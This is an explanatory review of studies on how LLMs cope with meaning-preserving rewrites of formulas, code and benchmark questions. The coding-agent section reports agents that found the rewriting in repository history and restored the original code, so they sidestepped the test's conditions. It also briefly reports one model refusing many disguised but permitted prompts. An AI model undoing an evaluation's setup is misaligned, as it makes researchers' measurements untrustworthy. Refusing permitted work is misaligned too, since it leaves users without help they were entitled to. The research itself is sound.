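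The experiment may exaggerate the effect of rewrite type for two reasons. The paper describes no separate set of prompts for ranking the types, so some may rank as harmful only because they happened to cause trouble with these formulas. The types also lengthen formulas by different amounts. Swapping the sides of an equation adds no symbols, while adding a number to both sides adds four. If most of the harmful types add symbols, the variants in the last row of the table are also longer than those in the second row.

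The 2024 results suggest that something besides length affects robustness. GPT-4's robustness was 57.77% for swapping sides, 51.99% for addition and 41.21% for subtraction. Adding a coefficient to both sides lengthens an equation about as much as subtracting it does, yet GPT-4's scores for the two differ by nearly 11 points. GPT-3.5's scores were much closer, at 23.4% for addition and 21.82% for subtraction.

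### A reasoning model and formal specifications

The team also tested o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On reasoning prompts at distance 5, with only the most harmful half of the transformation types, o4-mini's robustness dropped by just 1.95%. The average covers 21 prompts, so each one accounts for almost 5 points, and trouble with a single formula could explain a drop of this size.

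This was not necessarily the hardest test for o4-mini, because the team had ranked the types by their effect on GPT-3.5, and other types may harm o4-mini more.

Reasoning may explain o4-mini's advantage over GPT-4o, since a model that first simplifies x + b = a^b + b to x = a^b has undone the rewriting before it writes any code. But the two models also differ in other ways, including their training. Comparing GPT-4o with and without step-by-step prompting is fairer because the model stays the same, and there the prompting raised average robustness by only 3.5 points. The extra reasoning also takes time. For similar tasks, o4-mini needed about four times as long as GPT-4o and ten times as long as GPT-3.5.

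A separate test used the 19 Clover prompts, which use a formal language instead of ordinary English to specify what a program must do. One of them describes a program that takes two lists of numbers, a and b, and checks whether they share a number. If the program returns true, then a[i] == b[j] (the two numbers are equal) must hold for some positions i and j. The team replaced this condition with a[i]×7 − b[j]×7 == b[j]×7 − b[j]×7. The right-hand side is zero, so the new condition holds exactly when a[i] and b[j] are equal.

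GPT-4o wrote a correct program for the original specification, but its program for the variant behaved differently. This is surprising because the rest of the specification stayed the same and still included the simple form of the condition, in the negative: if the program returns false, a[i] != b[j] must hold for every pair of positions ("!=" means "is not equal to").

The team tested GPT-4o and o4-mini on the Clover prompts, using the most harmful half of the types, and robustness again fell as distance increased. The decline therefore also occurs outside requests in which English sentences surround a school-style equation.

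### Other explanations for the decline

The tested models wrote fewer correct programs for variants further from the original, but the results don't establish that the number of steps causes the errors, because formulas also tend to get longer with each step. The formula x = a^b has five symbols. Adding a term to both sides five times, without simplifying, brings it to 25. A model might do worse at distance 5 because it has five times as many symbols to process.

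Sarker and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of distance from the effect of length. In 2024 they concluded from the same data that robustness falls with both, and both versions of the paper propose shortening formulas as a remedy. Even if shortening helped, it wouldn't show which effect was responsible, because a shortened formula is usually also fewer steps from the original. Their rule set would allow a better comparison. Swapping sides, reordering a sum and renaming a variable all leave the length unchanged, so an experimenter could compare variants made only with these changes to variants that are equally distant but longer.

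At least one of the failures in 2024 had nothing to do with length. GPT-4 received the quadratic equation a×x² + b×x + c = 0 rewritten as a×x² + b×x = −c, which is one symbol shorter. The standard solution uses b² − 4×a×c, but GPT-4 wrote b² − 4×a×(−c), as though the −c on the right were the constant term on the left. With a = 1, b = 5 and c = 6, the correct solutions are −2 and −3, but this mistake gives 1 and −6. Textbooks nearly always give the solution for equations with zero on the right, so GPT-4 may have applied a familiar formula to an equation in a different form. GPT-4 got the quadratic right for some variants at larger syntactic distances, which neither distance nor length easily explains.

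#### Correctness and invariance

The syntactic robustness degree also counts failures on problems that the model can't solve in any form, because Sarker and colleagues deliberately made correctness part of the measure. The scores at distance 0 show how far the average falls after rewriting, but not how many prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

*MathAdv* (2026) counts these changes separately. It tests models on mathematical proofs, using problems that experts rewrote by hand, and counts the problems each model solved only in the original form and only in the rewritten form. For most models, the first number was larger. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved several problems only in the original form and none only in the rewritten form, although the counts were small.

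*RIDE* (2025), a study of rewritten mathematics questions, defines robustness only for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. It also applies McNemar's test, which ignores questions whose result stayed the same. Suppose the results of 12 questions changed, 10 from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If rewriting had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Running a similar test at each syntactic distance would show whether rewriting makes the model fail problems it had solved, without counting problems it could never solve.

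#### Ignored instructions

Some programs failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the formula. CodeLlama wrote a program that didn't read the user's input in about 600 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did the same in about 150. Both models sometimes wrote C++ or Python when the prompt asked for C. GPT-3.5 with DUP prompting left out the input in 18 cases, and in another 22 it produced only a comment containing the instruction to write code.

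Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that these failures lowered the scores, but the effect on the main finding is probably small. The 33 prompts have very roughly 2,500 variants, which gives about 13,000 programs per model. If each case is one program, the 600 cases are about 5% of CodeLlama's total and the 150 cases are about 1% of Llama-3.1-70B's. If a model ignores instructions equally often at every distance, its scores are lower throughout but don't fall any faster as distance grows. The failures could explain part of the decline only if longer or stranger formulas made them more frequent.

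Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations spelled out in words. In one part of the experiment, the models had to answer by writing Python code. The team recorded separately whether a model broke the output rules, wrote code that crashed, or wrote code that ran but gave the wrong answer. Requiring code helped some models that had done badly when answering directly, but it also led to more broken rules and crashes. Even when the code ran, whether a model got a problem right often still depended on how the problem was written.

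#### Few prompts and older models

The 4,000 variants come from only 52 formulas, and the main assessment uses 33. Variants of the same formula tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less information than 4,000 unrelated formulas would. The eight combinations of model and prompting method aren't independent evidence either, because they share variants and six of them use one of two GPT models. However, the same prompts appear at every distance, so the decline can't be due to harder problems at larger distances.

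Sarker and colleagues reply that nobody can test all formulas, that their prompts are diverse, and that others can extend the set. They also considered whether OpenAI's models might be learning from the team's earlier requests. They changed their access to the models several times during the experiments and saw no difference in the programs.

The tested models are old as of late 2026. The strong result for o4-mini suggests that newer models might lose little over five steps, though other kinds of rewriting still affect some of them. Nath and colleagues found some sensitivity to form in every model they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with modest differences in average accuracy. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents (models that edit software with some independence) are still sensitive to how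 the surrounding code is structured.

Newer models respond differently to more drastic changes to the text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did well, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised prompts. Among five open-weight models, average accuracy fell by up to 54%. However, decoding a zigzag is a different task from cancelling terms in an equation, and the experiment compares kinds of disguise rather than numbers of steps.

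## Controlled experiments on equivalent mathematical expressions and program code

Sarker and colleagues found that robustness falls as distance grows, but their models always had to turn a formula into a program. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) asked models to solve the mathematics directly. The benchmark starts from 100 university-level problems containing only formulas and short instructions: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions (which include many standard functions as special cases). The team rewrote these in several ways, for a total of 35,368 problems.

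### Replacing a factor with an expression equal to 1

One of the original problems is to find the limit of (2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0. For small x, tan(x/2) is close to x/2 + x³/24, so the part in brackets is close to 1 + x²/12. Raised to the power 3/x², this approaches e^(1/4), or about 1.284.

Shalyt and colleagues made a variant by multiplying the exponent by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), where F is a new symbol. Since sin(−Fx) = −sin(Fx) and squaring removes the minus sign, this factor equals sin²(Fx) + cos²(Fx), which is 1 for every F and x. The exponent is therefore still 3/x², and the limit is still e^(1/4). A model must either simplify the factor to 1, which takes one extra line of algebra, or find a limit with an unknown F in the exponent.

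The benchmark uses ten expressions that equal 1, five easy and five hard. An easy one is cosh²(Qx) − sinh²(Qx). A hard one is tan(Qx), expanded with the tangent addition formula as the tangent of x + x(Q−1), divided by tan(Qx). Some of the ten need extra conditions. For example, ln(x)·log_x(Q)/ln(Q) is defined only for positive x, which is presumably why x approaches 0 only from above in the rewritten limit problems. The answer doesn't change, because the original limit is the same from both sides.

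These equivalence variants make up 19,330 of the problems. Most of the others have a different answer from the original. Inserting the symbols A, B and C into the limit problem changes the answer to A·e^(C/4), and inserting 17, 91 and 57 instead changes it to 17·e^(57/4). Such problems test whether a model can apply a method to a new case, not whether it gives the same answer to the same question.

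The table shows the percentage of problems that six models solved without running any code.

| Model | Originals | Equivalence variants | Added symbols | Added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 38.7 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 39.2 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 64.1 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 84.7 | 75.9 | 72.6 |

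GPT-4.1 scored about half as high on the equivalence variants as on the originals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 89% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 85%. The bottom three models, which can all reason at length before they answer, did better on the equivalence variants than on problems with added symbols, whereas the top three did much worse. This is likely because simplifying first can turn an equivalence variant back into the original but cannot remove a symbol that belongs in the answer.

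The first two columns weight the original problems differently, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of rewriting. The benchmark's counts imply that a problem with five places for a replacement has 290 equivalence variants, while one with two places has 60. If problems with more places are harder or easier than average, the gap partly reflects that. The weighting can't explain the contrast between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, though, since both received the same problems.

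Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the 35,368 problems measure a model's average only about as precisely as 1,440 unrelated questions would, because variants of the same original problem are not independent.

### One hard replacement or several easy ones

Each equivalence variant has either one replacement or a replacement in all of the two to five available places. If we count each replacement as one transformation, we can compare the effect of the number of transformations with the effect of their difficulty.

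Both the number and the difficulty of replacements affected error rates. For most models, several easy replacements caused more errors than one hard replacement. But hard replacements caused more errors than the same number of easy ones, so two variants at the same distance can differ a lot in difficulty. A few models made more errors with one hard replacement than with several easy ones, and Shalyt and colleagues do not determine why.

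The comparison covers only the two extremes, since no variant of a five-place problem has, say, three replacements. The team also added symbols one at a time, and in that test success rose slightly for most models at three and four symbols. Shalyt and colleagues think the rise comes from the original problems, because only some have room for that many symbols, and those were easier to begin with.

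### Length and added algebra

Results on some of the benchmark's simplest variants suggest that length does not fully explain the errors. Shalyt and colleagues replaced every added symbol with the number 1, which turns the limit problem into 1·(2·tan(1·x/2)/(1·x))^(1·3/(1·x)²). This made some expressions only 3–4% longer, yet in some cases success fell by 50–100% relative to the originals. Other variants were much longer than their originals but caused no drop. These figures describe selected cases, not averages, and each model answered each problem only once, so some failures may be due to variation between runs.

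The team also compared adding symbols to an expression with adding one-digit numbers, which lengthen it equally. The symbols caused more errors, which again shows that something besides length matters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form, because a model has to carry a symbol through to the answer, while it can often combine a number with others along the way.

A more serious rival explanation is that most equivalence variants require extra simplification. Shalyt and colleagues checked that the models could simplify each of the ten expressions on its own. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the more complex structure of the whole problem, not from the expressions themselves.

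But a model that can simplify an expression once may not do so every time. In a variant, the model has to find where each expression begins and ends inside a larger formula, simplify it, and then solve the problem. If it handles each replacement correctly 84% of the time, it would get all four right in about half of its attempts (0.84^4 ≈ 0.50), which is enough to halve its score, as happened to GPT-4.1. Even at 95% per replacement, it would fail on about 19% of the problems it could otherwise solve.

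Results from the algebra library SymPy are another reason to consider the added work as an explanation. SymPy solved all 100 originals but only 21.9% of the equivalence variants. It applies fixed rules and has no training text, so unfamiliar wording can't explain its failures. The drop looks larger than it would on a random set of problems because the team had checked every original with algebra software before including it. Still, SymPy could not reduce two of the five hard expressions to 1 even on their own.

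This may also explain why letting a model run code didn't always help. GPT-4.1 solved 31.3% of the equivalence variants with Python and 38.7% without it. For one integral, GPT-4o and the algebra software each failed alone. They succeeded together when the team told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution before using the software, so in that case at least, the obstacle was the unsimplified form.

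Unlike the other variants, those with extra 1s require hardly any additional algebra. When a model solves the original but consistently fails on such a variant, neither length nor added work convincingly explains the failure.

### The original problem and its answer in the prompt

A model's training data may include some of the original problems, since 55 of them come from existing benchmarks and competitions. To see how much this could distort the scores, Shalyt and colleagues put an original problem and its answer in the prompt, followed by a variant to solve.

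| Model | Gain on variants with extra 1s | Gain on variants with three-digit numbers or three symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 43.5% | 6.8% |

The variants with extra 1s have the same answer as the original, so a model can get them right by copying that answer. The other variants have new answers, and showing the model the original problem and its answer helped little on them. Shalyt and colleagues infer that memorising the originals would barely affect scores on the harder variants, because remembering a problem from training should help less than being shown it with its answer.

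We can't infer from the large gains for GPT-4o and Nemotron how sensitive these models are to form. GPT-4o solved only 40% of the originals, so much of its gain could come from copying answers to problems it could not solve in any form. The equivalence variants with disguised 1s would be a more revealing test. Their answers are also identical to the one in the prompt, so a model that recognised the two problems as the same would succeed on all of them. The paper reports no such results for these variants.

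### Adversaries limited to k transformations

Researchers counted transformations of program code before large language models were widely used. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues studied small neural networks that predict a function's name from its code. One network correctly predicted the name `indexOfTarget` for a Java function, but predicted `search` after the team added a few print statements that don't affect the function's result.

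Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a k-adversary as a procedure that applies k transformations from a fixed list to a program x. It searches for the sequence q of k transformations that maximizes L(q(x), y), where y is the correct name and L measures how wrong the network's output is.

The search grows quickly with the number of steps. The team's eight transformations give 8 sequences of one step, 64 of two and 32,768 of five, and many steps also need details such as a new variable name. The team therefore tried every sequence with these details left blank, then used the network's internal calculations to estimate which words would do the most harm in the blanks.

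The effect of a single transformation ranged from none to a large loss. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the predicted name contains most of the correct words and few wrong ones. For the code2seq network, which started at 41.4%, inserting a print statement lowered the score by 3.8 points with random text and 10.2 points with carefully chosen text. Renaming a local variable did not lower the score when the new name was random, but lowered it by 2.5 points when the name was chosen carefully.

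A k-adversary measures worst-case performance, whereas Sarker and colleagues report averages. If one of the available transformations leaves a program unchanged, the adversary can reuse its best attack with k − 1 steps and apply that transformation as the last step. The model's worst-case performance therefore can't improve as k grows, even if typical variants get no harder. k counts the steps applied rather than the net change to the program, because the definition allows two steps to cancel.

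Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that networks trained against one-step adversaries were more robust to longer sequences. This suggests that at least some of the errors after several steps can also be caused by a single step.

### Composed transformations in clone detection

In software engineering, two pieces of code that do the same job are called clones, even if they look different. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors, which are programs that decide whether two pieces of code are clones. They rewrote one piece in each pair without changing its behaviour, so the correct decision stayed the same.

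Their 51 transformations include renaming variables, writing 5 as 5 + 0, turning one kind of loop into another and inserting branches that never run. A set called LIGHT11 contains 11 of them, and ALL51 is the full set. Each transformation applies wherever the code allows, so a program can undergo far more than 51 edits. The team ran more than 1,100 programs before and after applying ALL51 and found no difference in behaviour.

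The detectors Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are large language models that answer yes or no to a prompt. Jev receives the same instructions but returns a score instead of text. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are much smaller language models pretrained on code and text. For clone detection, researchers train them further to classify pairs of code, so they don't write replies. The Mamba detector is also a pretrained model adapted in this way. The other seven detectors are specialised classifiers.

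The F1 score for clone detection is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of pairs labelled as clones that are clones) and R is recall (the share of clones that the detector finds). The table gives F1 scores for CodeBERT and the four prompted detectors on two sets of competition programs, one from Google Code Jam and one called OJClone.

| Detector | Code Jam, original | Code Jam, ALL51 | OJClone, original | OJClone, ALL51 |
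|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.06% | 19.89% | 99.70% | 52.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.72% | 68.34% | 85.92% | 82.95% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.24% | 73.20% | 93.93% | 91.94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.48% | 57.55% | 96.50% | 82.55% |
| Jev | 99.75% | 91.44% | 93.62% | 92.47% |

CodeBERT fell from nearly perfect to almost useless on the Code Jam programs. The prompted detectors lost less, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, still lost 41 points. Its precision stayed at 100% while its recall fell from 97% to 40.4%, so it missed many rewritten clones but never mistook unrelated programs for clones.

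LIGHT11, the smaller set of transformations, usually lowered scores less than ALL51. Over repeated rewrites of the Code Jam programs, GPT-OSS-20B lost an average of 2.24 points with LIGHT11 and 27.18 with ALL51. We can't attribute the difference to the number of transformations alone, since ALL51 also includes types that LIGHT11 lacks. But Toma, a classifier based on word-level features, lost most of its score on a third dataset, BigCloneBench, with LIGHT11 alone.

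Some of the errors occur because rewriting makes programs too long for CodeBERT, but many occur in programs that fit. CodeBERT can process only about 398 tokens of each rewritten program, and the software cuts off the rest. Xu and colleagues looked at clone pairs that CodeBERT had classified correctly before rewriting, and compared programs that rewriting had pushed over this limit with similar programs still within it. Among the Code Jam programs, CodeBERT changed its decision for 15.8% of those over the limit and 8.8% of those within it.

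In one Code Jam program, renaming 15 variables and other identifiers made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs it had previously recognised. The changes, such as `numCases` to `lie` and `caseNum` to `nPeeks`, added no computation and hardly affected the program's length. Swapping independent statements, or the two sides of a sum, changed 90% of the Code Jam programs but lowered CodeBERT's score by only 0.12 points, while inserting or removing redundant code lowered it by 74.27 points.

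### Whether equal counts mean equal difficulty

Counting the transformations would be enough to predict a model's errors if each one were equally hard for the model. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) compares three simple rewrites of code in SystemVerilog, a language engineers use to describe and check computer chips.

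The models had to write assertions, which are formal statements of what a design must do. Suppose the code sets x to y if a is true, and otherwise sets x to z if b is true. A correct assertion about z must state both that b is true and that a is false. Aditi tested two open models on 40 programs containing 295 such assignments. The table shows how each rewrite changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

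| Rewrite | Example | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the order of conditions | "a and b and c" becomes "c and b and a" | −2.9 | +5.0 |
| Renaming identifiers | `valid` becomes `id_000` | −1.0 | +9.8 |
| Adding redundant parentheses | "a and b" becomes "((a) and (b))" | −11.2 | −4.1 |

Extra parentheses lowered Qwen's score by 11.2 points and new names lowered it by only 1.0, although each rewrite uses one rule. The larger drop is surprising because the parentheses add no algebra and, if anything, make the grouping clearer. They do add length, while reversing the conditions doesn't.

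The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With 40 programs, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of parentheses on Qwen runs from −21.3 to −2.2 points, and the interval for renaming runs from −7.3 to +5.2. These two intervals overlap, and the renaming interval includes zero, as do the other four in the table.

Renaming raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%, but it made 31 correct assertions wrong while correcting 60 others. Aditi ran the models at temperature 0 on a single computer, so variation between runs probably explains few of these changes. Neutral names may have removed misleading hints in some programs and useful hints in others.

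The two rewrites have the same count if we count rules, since each uses one. They may differ if we count individual changes, because a program with five names needs five renamings but may have room for dozens of parentheses. In that case, the more harmful rewrite may have been the larger one.

Xu and colleagues recorded the number of edits, which allows a stricter comparison. On the Code Jam programs, they repeatedly inserted either short pointless calculations or branches that never run. After four rounds, each method had made about 118 edits per program and made the code about 4.35 times as long. Across the ten detectors that don't use prompts, the median drop in F1 was 70.34 points for the calculations and 48.39 for the branches. The calculations were therefore harder for these detectors to handle than the branches, even though the edit counts and code length were about the same.

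More edits didn't always do more harm. On OJClone, adding zero to numbers took about 45 edits per program and reduced performance by 3.99 points, while rewriting `true` as "not false" and similar changes took about 36 edits and reduced it by 6.87 points.

The same experiment shows how losses build up when one type of edit is repeated. Inserting calculations lowered F1 by about 25 points in each of the first two rounds and about 10 in each of the next two. This resembles the curve for independent failures, though losses must eventually slow in any case because F1 can't go below zero. Inserting unused variables lowered F1 by only 1.93 points in the first round but by a total of 27.05 after four, with most of the loss in the later rounds. Neither a constant loss per round nor independent failures would produce that pattern.

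Repetition hardly affected some detectors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on the Code Jam programs stayed close to its original value through all four rounds, even though ALL51 lowered it by 41 points. Mixing many types of transformation seems to affect this model more than repeating one.

### Coding agents and rewritten repositories

Clone detectors compare two short programs, whereas a coding agent has to find and fix a fault somewhere in a repository, which holds all of a software project's files. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* tests whether agents still succeed after a program has rewritten the repository without changing what the code does.

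The researchers took 54 real faults from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (28) and SWE-bench Pro (26). They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code). The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode offers many tools. The four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks make 16 configurations.

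A program made each variant by picking 3 of 14 transformations at random and applying each to about 70% of the suitable places in the files it selected. The selected files always included those the agent would have to edit. The transformations directly affected about 7% of the lines in a typical variant. Some resemble a developer's ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others add decoys, such as a useless function whose name is taken from the bug report.

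Each agent worked on every original repository 20 times and on 20 variants once each, for a total of 17,280 runs. The repeated runs on the original let the researchers separate the effect of rewriting from variation between runs. For a fixed number of runs, using a new variant each time gives a more precise average than testing fewer variants repeatedly.

The agents fixed fewer faults after rewriting in 13 of the 16 configurations, but the drops were small. The largest was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 faults accounted for about two-thirds of it. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in six configurations, compared with about one expected if rewriting had no effect.

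Rewriting hardly changed which models fixed the most faults. The order of the models stayed the same for three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen, which had been only 0.2 points apart, swapped places.

The models' order is much less stable when they are ranked by how little they lost. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models with mini-SWE-agent, losing 0.2 points, but the least robust with OpenCode, losing 5.2 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most of any model with mini-SWE-agent and the least with OpenCode. Many of these differences could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the experiment found no model reliably more robust than the others.

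On SWE-bench Verified, rewriting also raised the cost of runs in which the agent fixed the fault, by up to 23%, with increases in all eight configurations. Some of the extra effort appears in the agents' logs. Claude Opus 4.5 searched one repository for a term from the fault report and found several planted strings containing it. In another repository, it spent time simplifying conditions that the rewriting had made needlessly complicated. Added work is therefore a plausible cause of the failures here too, though it includes finding the right code as well as understanding it.

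Some agents noticed the rewriting and undid it. MiniMax found the changes in a repository's history and restored the earlier version before making its own fix. The researchers had limited the number of decoys because agents did this so often in early trials. When an agent still did it, it worked on the original code, so the measured drops are smaller than they would otherwise be.

Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. The experiment also tested only one amount of rewriting. The researchers propose varying the share of suitable places that the program rewrites, from 10% to 90%, while keeping the same mix of transformations. They expect agents' performance to stay fairly steady up to some threshold and then decline, but have not yet run this test.

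## Controlled experiments on reworded questions and instructions

Ordinary language has no agreed set of rewriting rules like those for formulas and code, so researchers who reword prompts seldom count the steps from one wording to another. They usually compare kinds of rewording, such as synonyms and changes in grammar, or sort rewrites into levels from mild to severe.

A benchmark prompt typically contains an instruction that stays the same throughout a task and a question that changes. Earlier studies reworded only the instruction. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand. They then measured how similarly the tested models ranked under different versions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word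 without a given letter, agreement was only 0.27 to 0.54. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo came first with one version of an instruction and last with an equivalent one. They tested each version on only 100 examples, so chance could explain differences of a few points.

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 types of rewording on the instructions for 120 tasks. The effects on five models were small, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. Vocabulary changes and syntax changes had nearly the same median gain. The effects may have been small because each prompt also included several worked examples, which show a model what to do however the instruction is phrased.

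### Synonyms and changes of grammar

More recent studies reword the questions themselves. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the benchmarks MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 20 clinical cases with open questions, and another language model grades the answers out of 50 by how well they follow medical guidelines.

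The team made two new versions of each benchmark. For one, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a program analysed each sentence and checked whether any of eight grammatical transformations could apply, such as changing active to passive or "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him". Llama then carried one out. The table shows the average losses across all 23 models.

| Benchmark | Loss with synonyms | Loss with changed grammar |
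|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

A few scores rose, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Five models did better on AMEGA after the grammatical changes, by at most 0.8 points. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, gained 0.3 points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms and 0.5 when the grammar was changed. It had scored only 13.3% on the original MMLU questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often failed to name an option at all.

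Larger models weren't consistently more robust. On MMLU, they lost more points than smaller ones when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss. On SQuAD and AMEGA, they tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

The MMLU result arises at least partly because weak models score closer to chance and so have fewer points to lose. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 62.8%, which is 37.8 points above chance, and it lost 8.1 of those points (21%) when words were replaced with synonyms. Llama-3.3-70B started 55.4 points above chance and lost 9.3 of them (17%). By this measure, the larger model was slightly more robust.

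#### When a synonym replaces a technical name

An example from the paper suggests that some of the loss on MMLU isn't a failure of robustness. The question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The grammatical version left the four answer options unchanged, but the synonym version changed all of them.

| Original option | Synonym version |
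|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities (correct) |

Replacing "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with the description "ladder of necessities" turns a test of whether a model knows the name into a test of whether it can recognise the theory from an unusual description. A person who knew the name might hesitate over the new options.

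The correct option is still the best of the four here, but other replacements could leave a question with no correct option. In contract law, for example, "consideration" means something of value that each side gives the other. Replacing it with "thoughtfulness", a synonym in everyday English, would make the right option wrong. Kostić and colleagues told Llama to keep specialist terms, but the Maslow example shows that it didn't always.

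The results on SQuAD support this explanation. The team required Llama to keep the words of the correct answer unchanged in the passage, and synonyms hurt performance only slightly more than grammatical changes did. But SQuAD also differs from MMLU in that the prompt contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Repeating the MMLU experiment with synonyms in the questions, while leaving the answer options unchanged, would test the explanation more directly.

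#### Unequal distances

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure. But their two versions of a question can be at very different distances from the original. In the Maslow example, the synonym version replaces ten words (counting each hyphenated word as one), while the grammatical version changes two sentences from active to passive, so the distances are ten and two if each change counts as one transformation. Some questions may also have no sentence that fits any of the eight grammatical transformations, which would reduce the average loss from changed grammar.

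The experiment has only one synonym version and one grammatical version of each question, so it can't show how accuracy varies with the number of changes. An experimenter could compare the two kinds of change fairly by replacing one, two, three or more words in each question and testing each version against one with the same number of grammatical changes.

### Lower scores but similar rankings

Lunardi and colleagues changed less of each prompt than Kostić and colleagues did. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question and kept the answer options, their order and the instruction the same. The average model still gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

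To measure the effect on accuracy, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by choosing one wording of every question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the middle half of these versions, 5 scored within that range, and 1 scored below it. The other five benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Losses were therefore common, but they may have been small. Each version contains thousands of questions, so scores vary little between versions, and a very small loss is enough to put a model outside the middle half.

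The prompt for GPT-4o mini included an instruction to complete sentence fragments in a natural way, which may have changed some questions. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, each question is an unfinished description and the options are possible continuations. If GPT-4o mini finished the description itself, the correct continuation might no longer fit.

Adding more paraphrases increased the number of different answers per question, which Lunardi and colleagues describe as growing confusion. But this number counts every answer given so far, so adding a prompt can't lower it. The fifth paraphrase wasn't designed to be further from the original than the first, and average accuracy was 54% on both. The result therefore doesn't show that reliability falls with distance.

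The models' ranking hardly changed. Both teams measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues found the following values.

| Benchmark | Tau with synonyms | Tau with changed grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.87 |

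With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs switched order, and 0.98 means that two or three did.

The two studies agree on MMLU, the only benchmark they share. Kostić and colleagues' rankings were less stable only on their other two benchmarks, neither of which is multiple-choice. The replaced answer options on MMLU therefore can't have caused the difference between the studies, though they may have lowered the scores.

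A more likely reason is that the models had similar scores to begin with. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place when words were replaced with synonyms. These ranks match a score for how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one. GPT-4.1 Nano started at 94.1 on that score and lost 2.1 points, while the four models that overtook it started between 93.7 and 94.0 and lost 1.5 to 1.7. On AMEGA, 8 of the 23 models originally scored between 36.0 and 38.1 out of 50. The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so small losses were less likely to reorder them.

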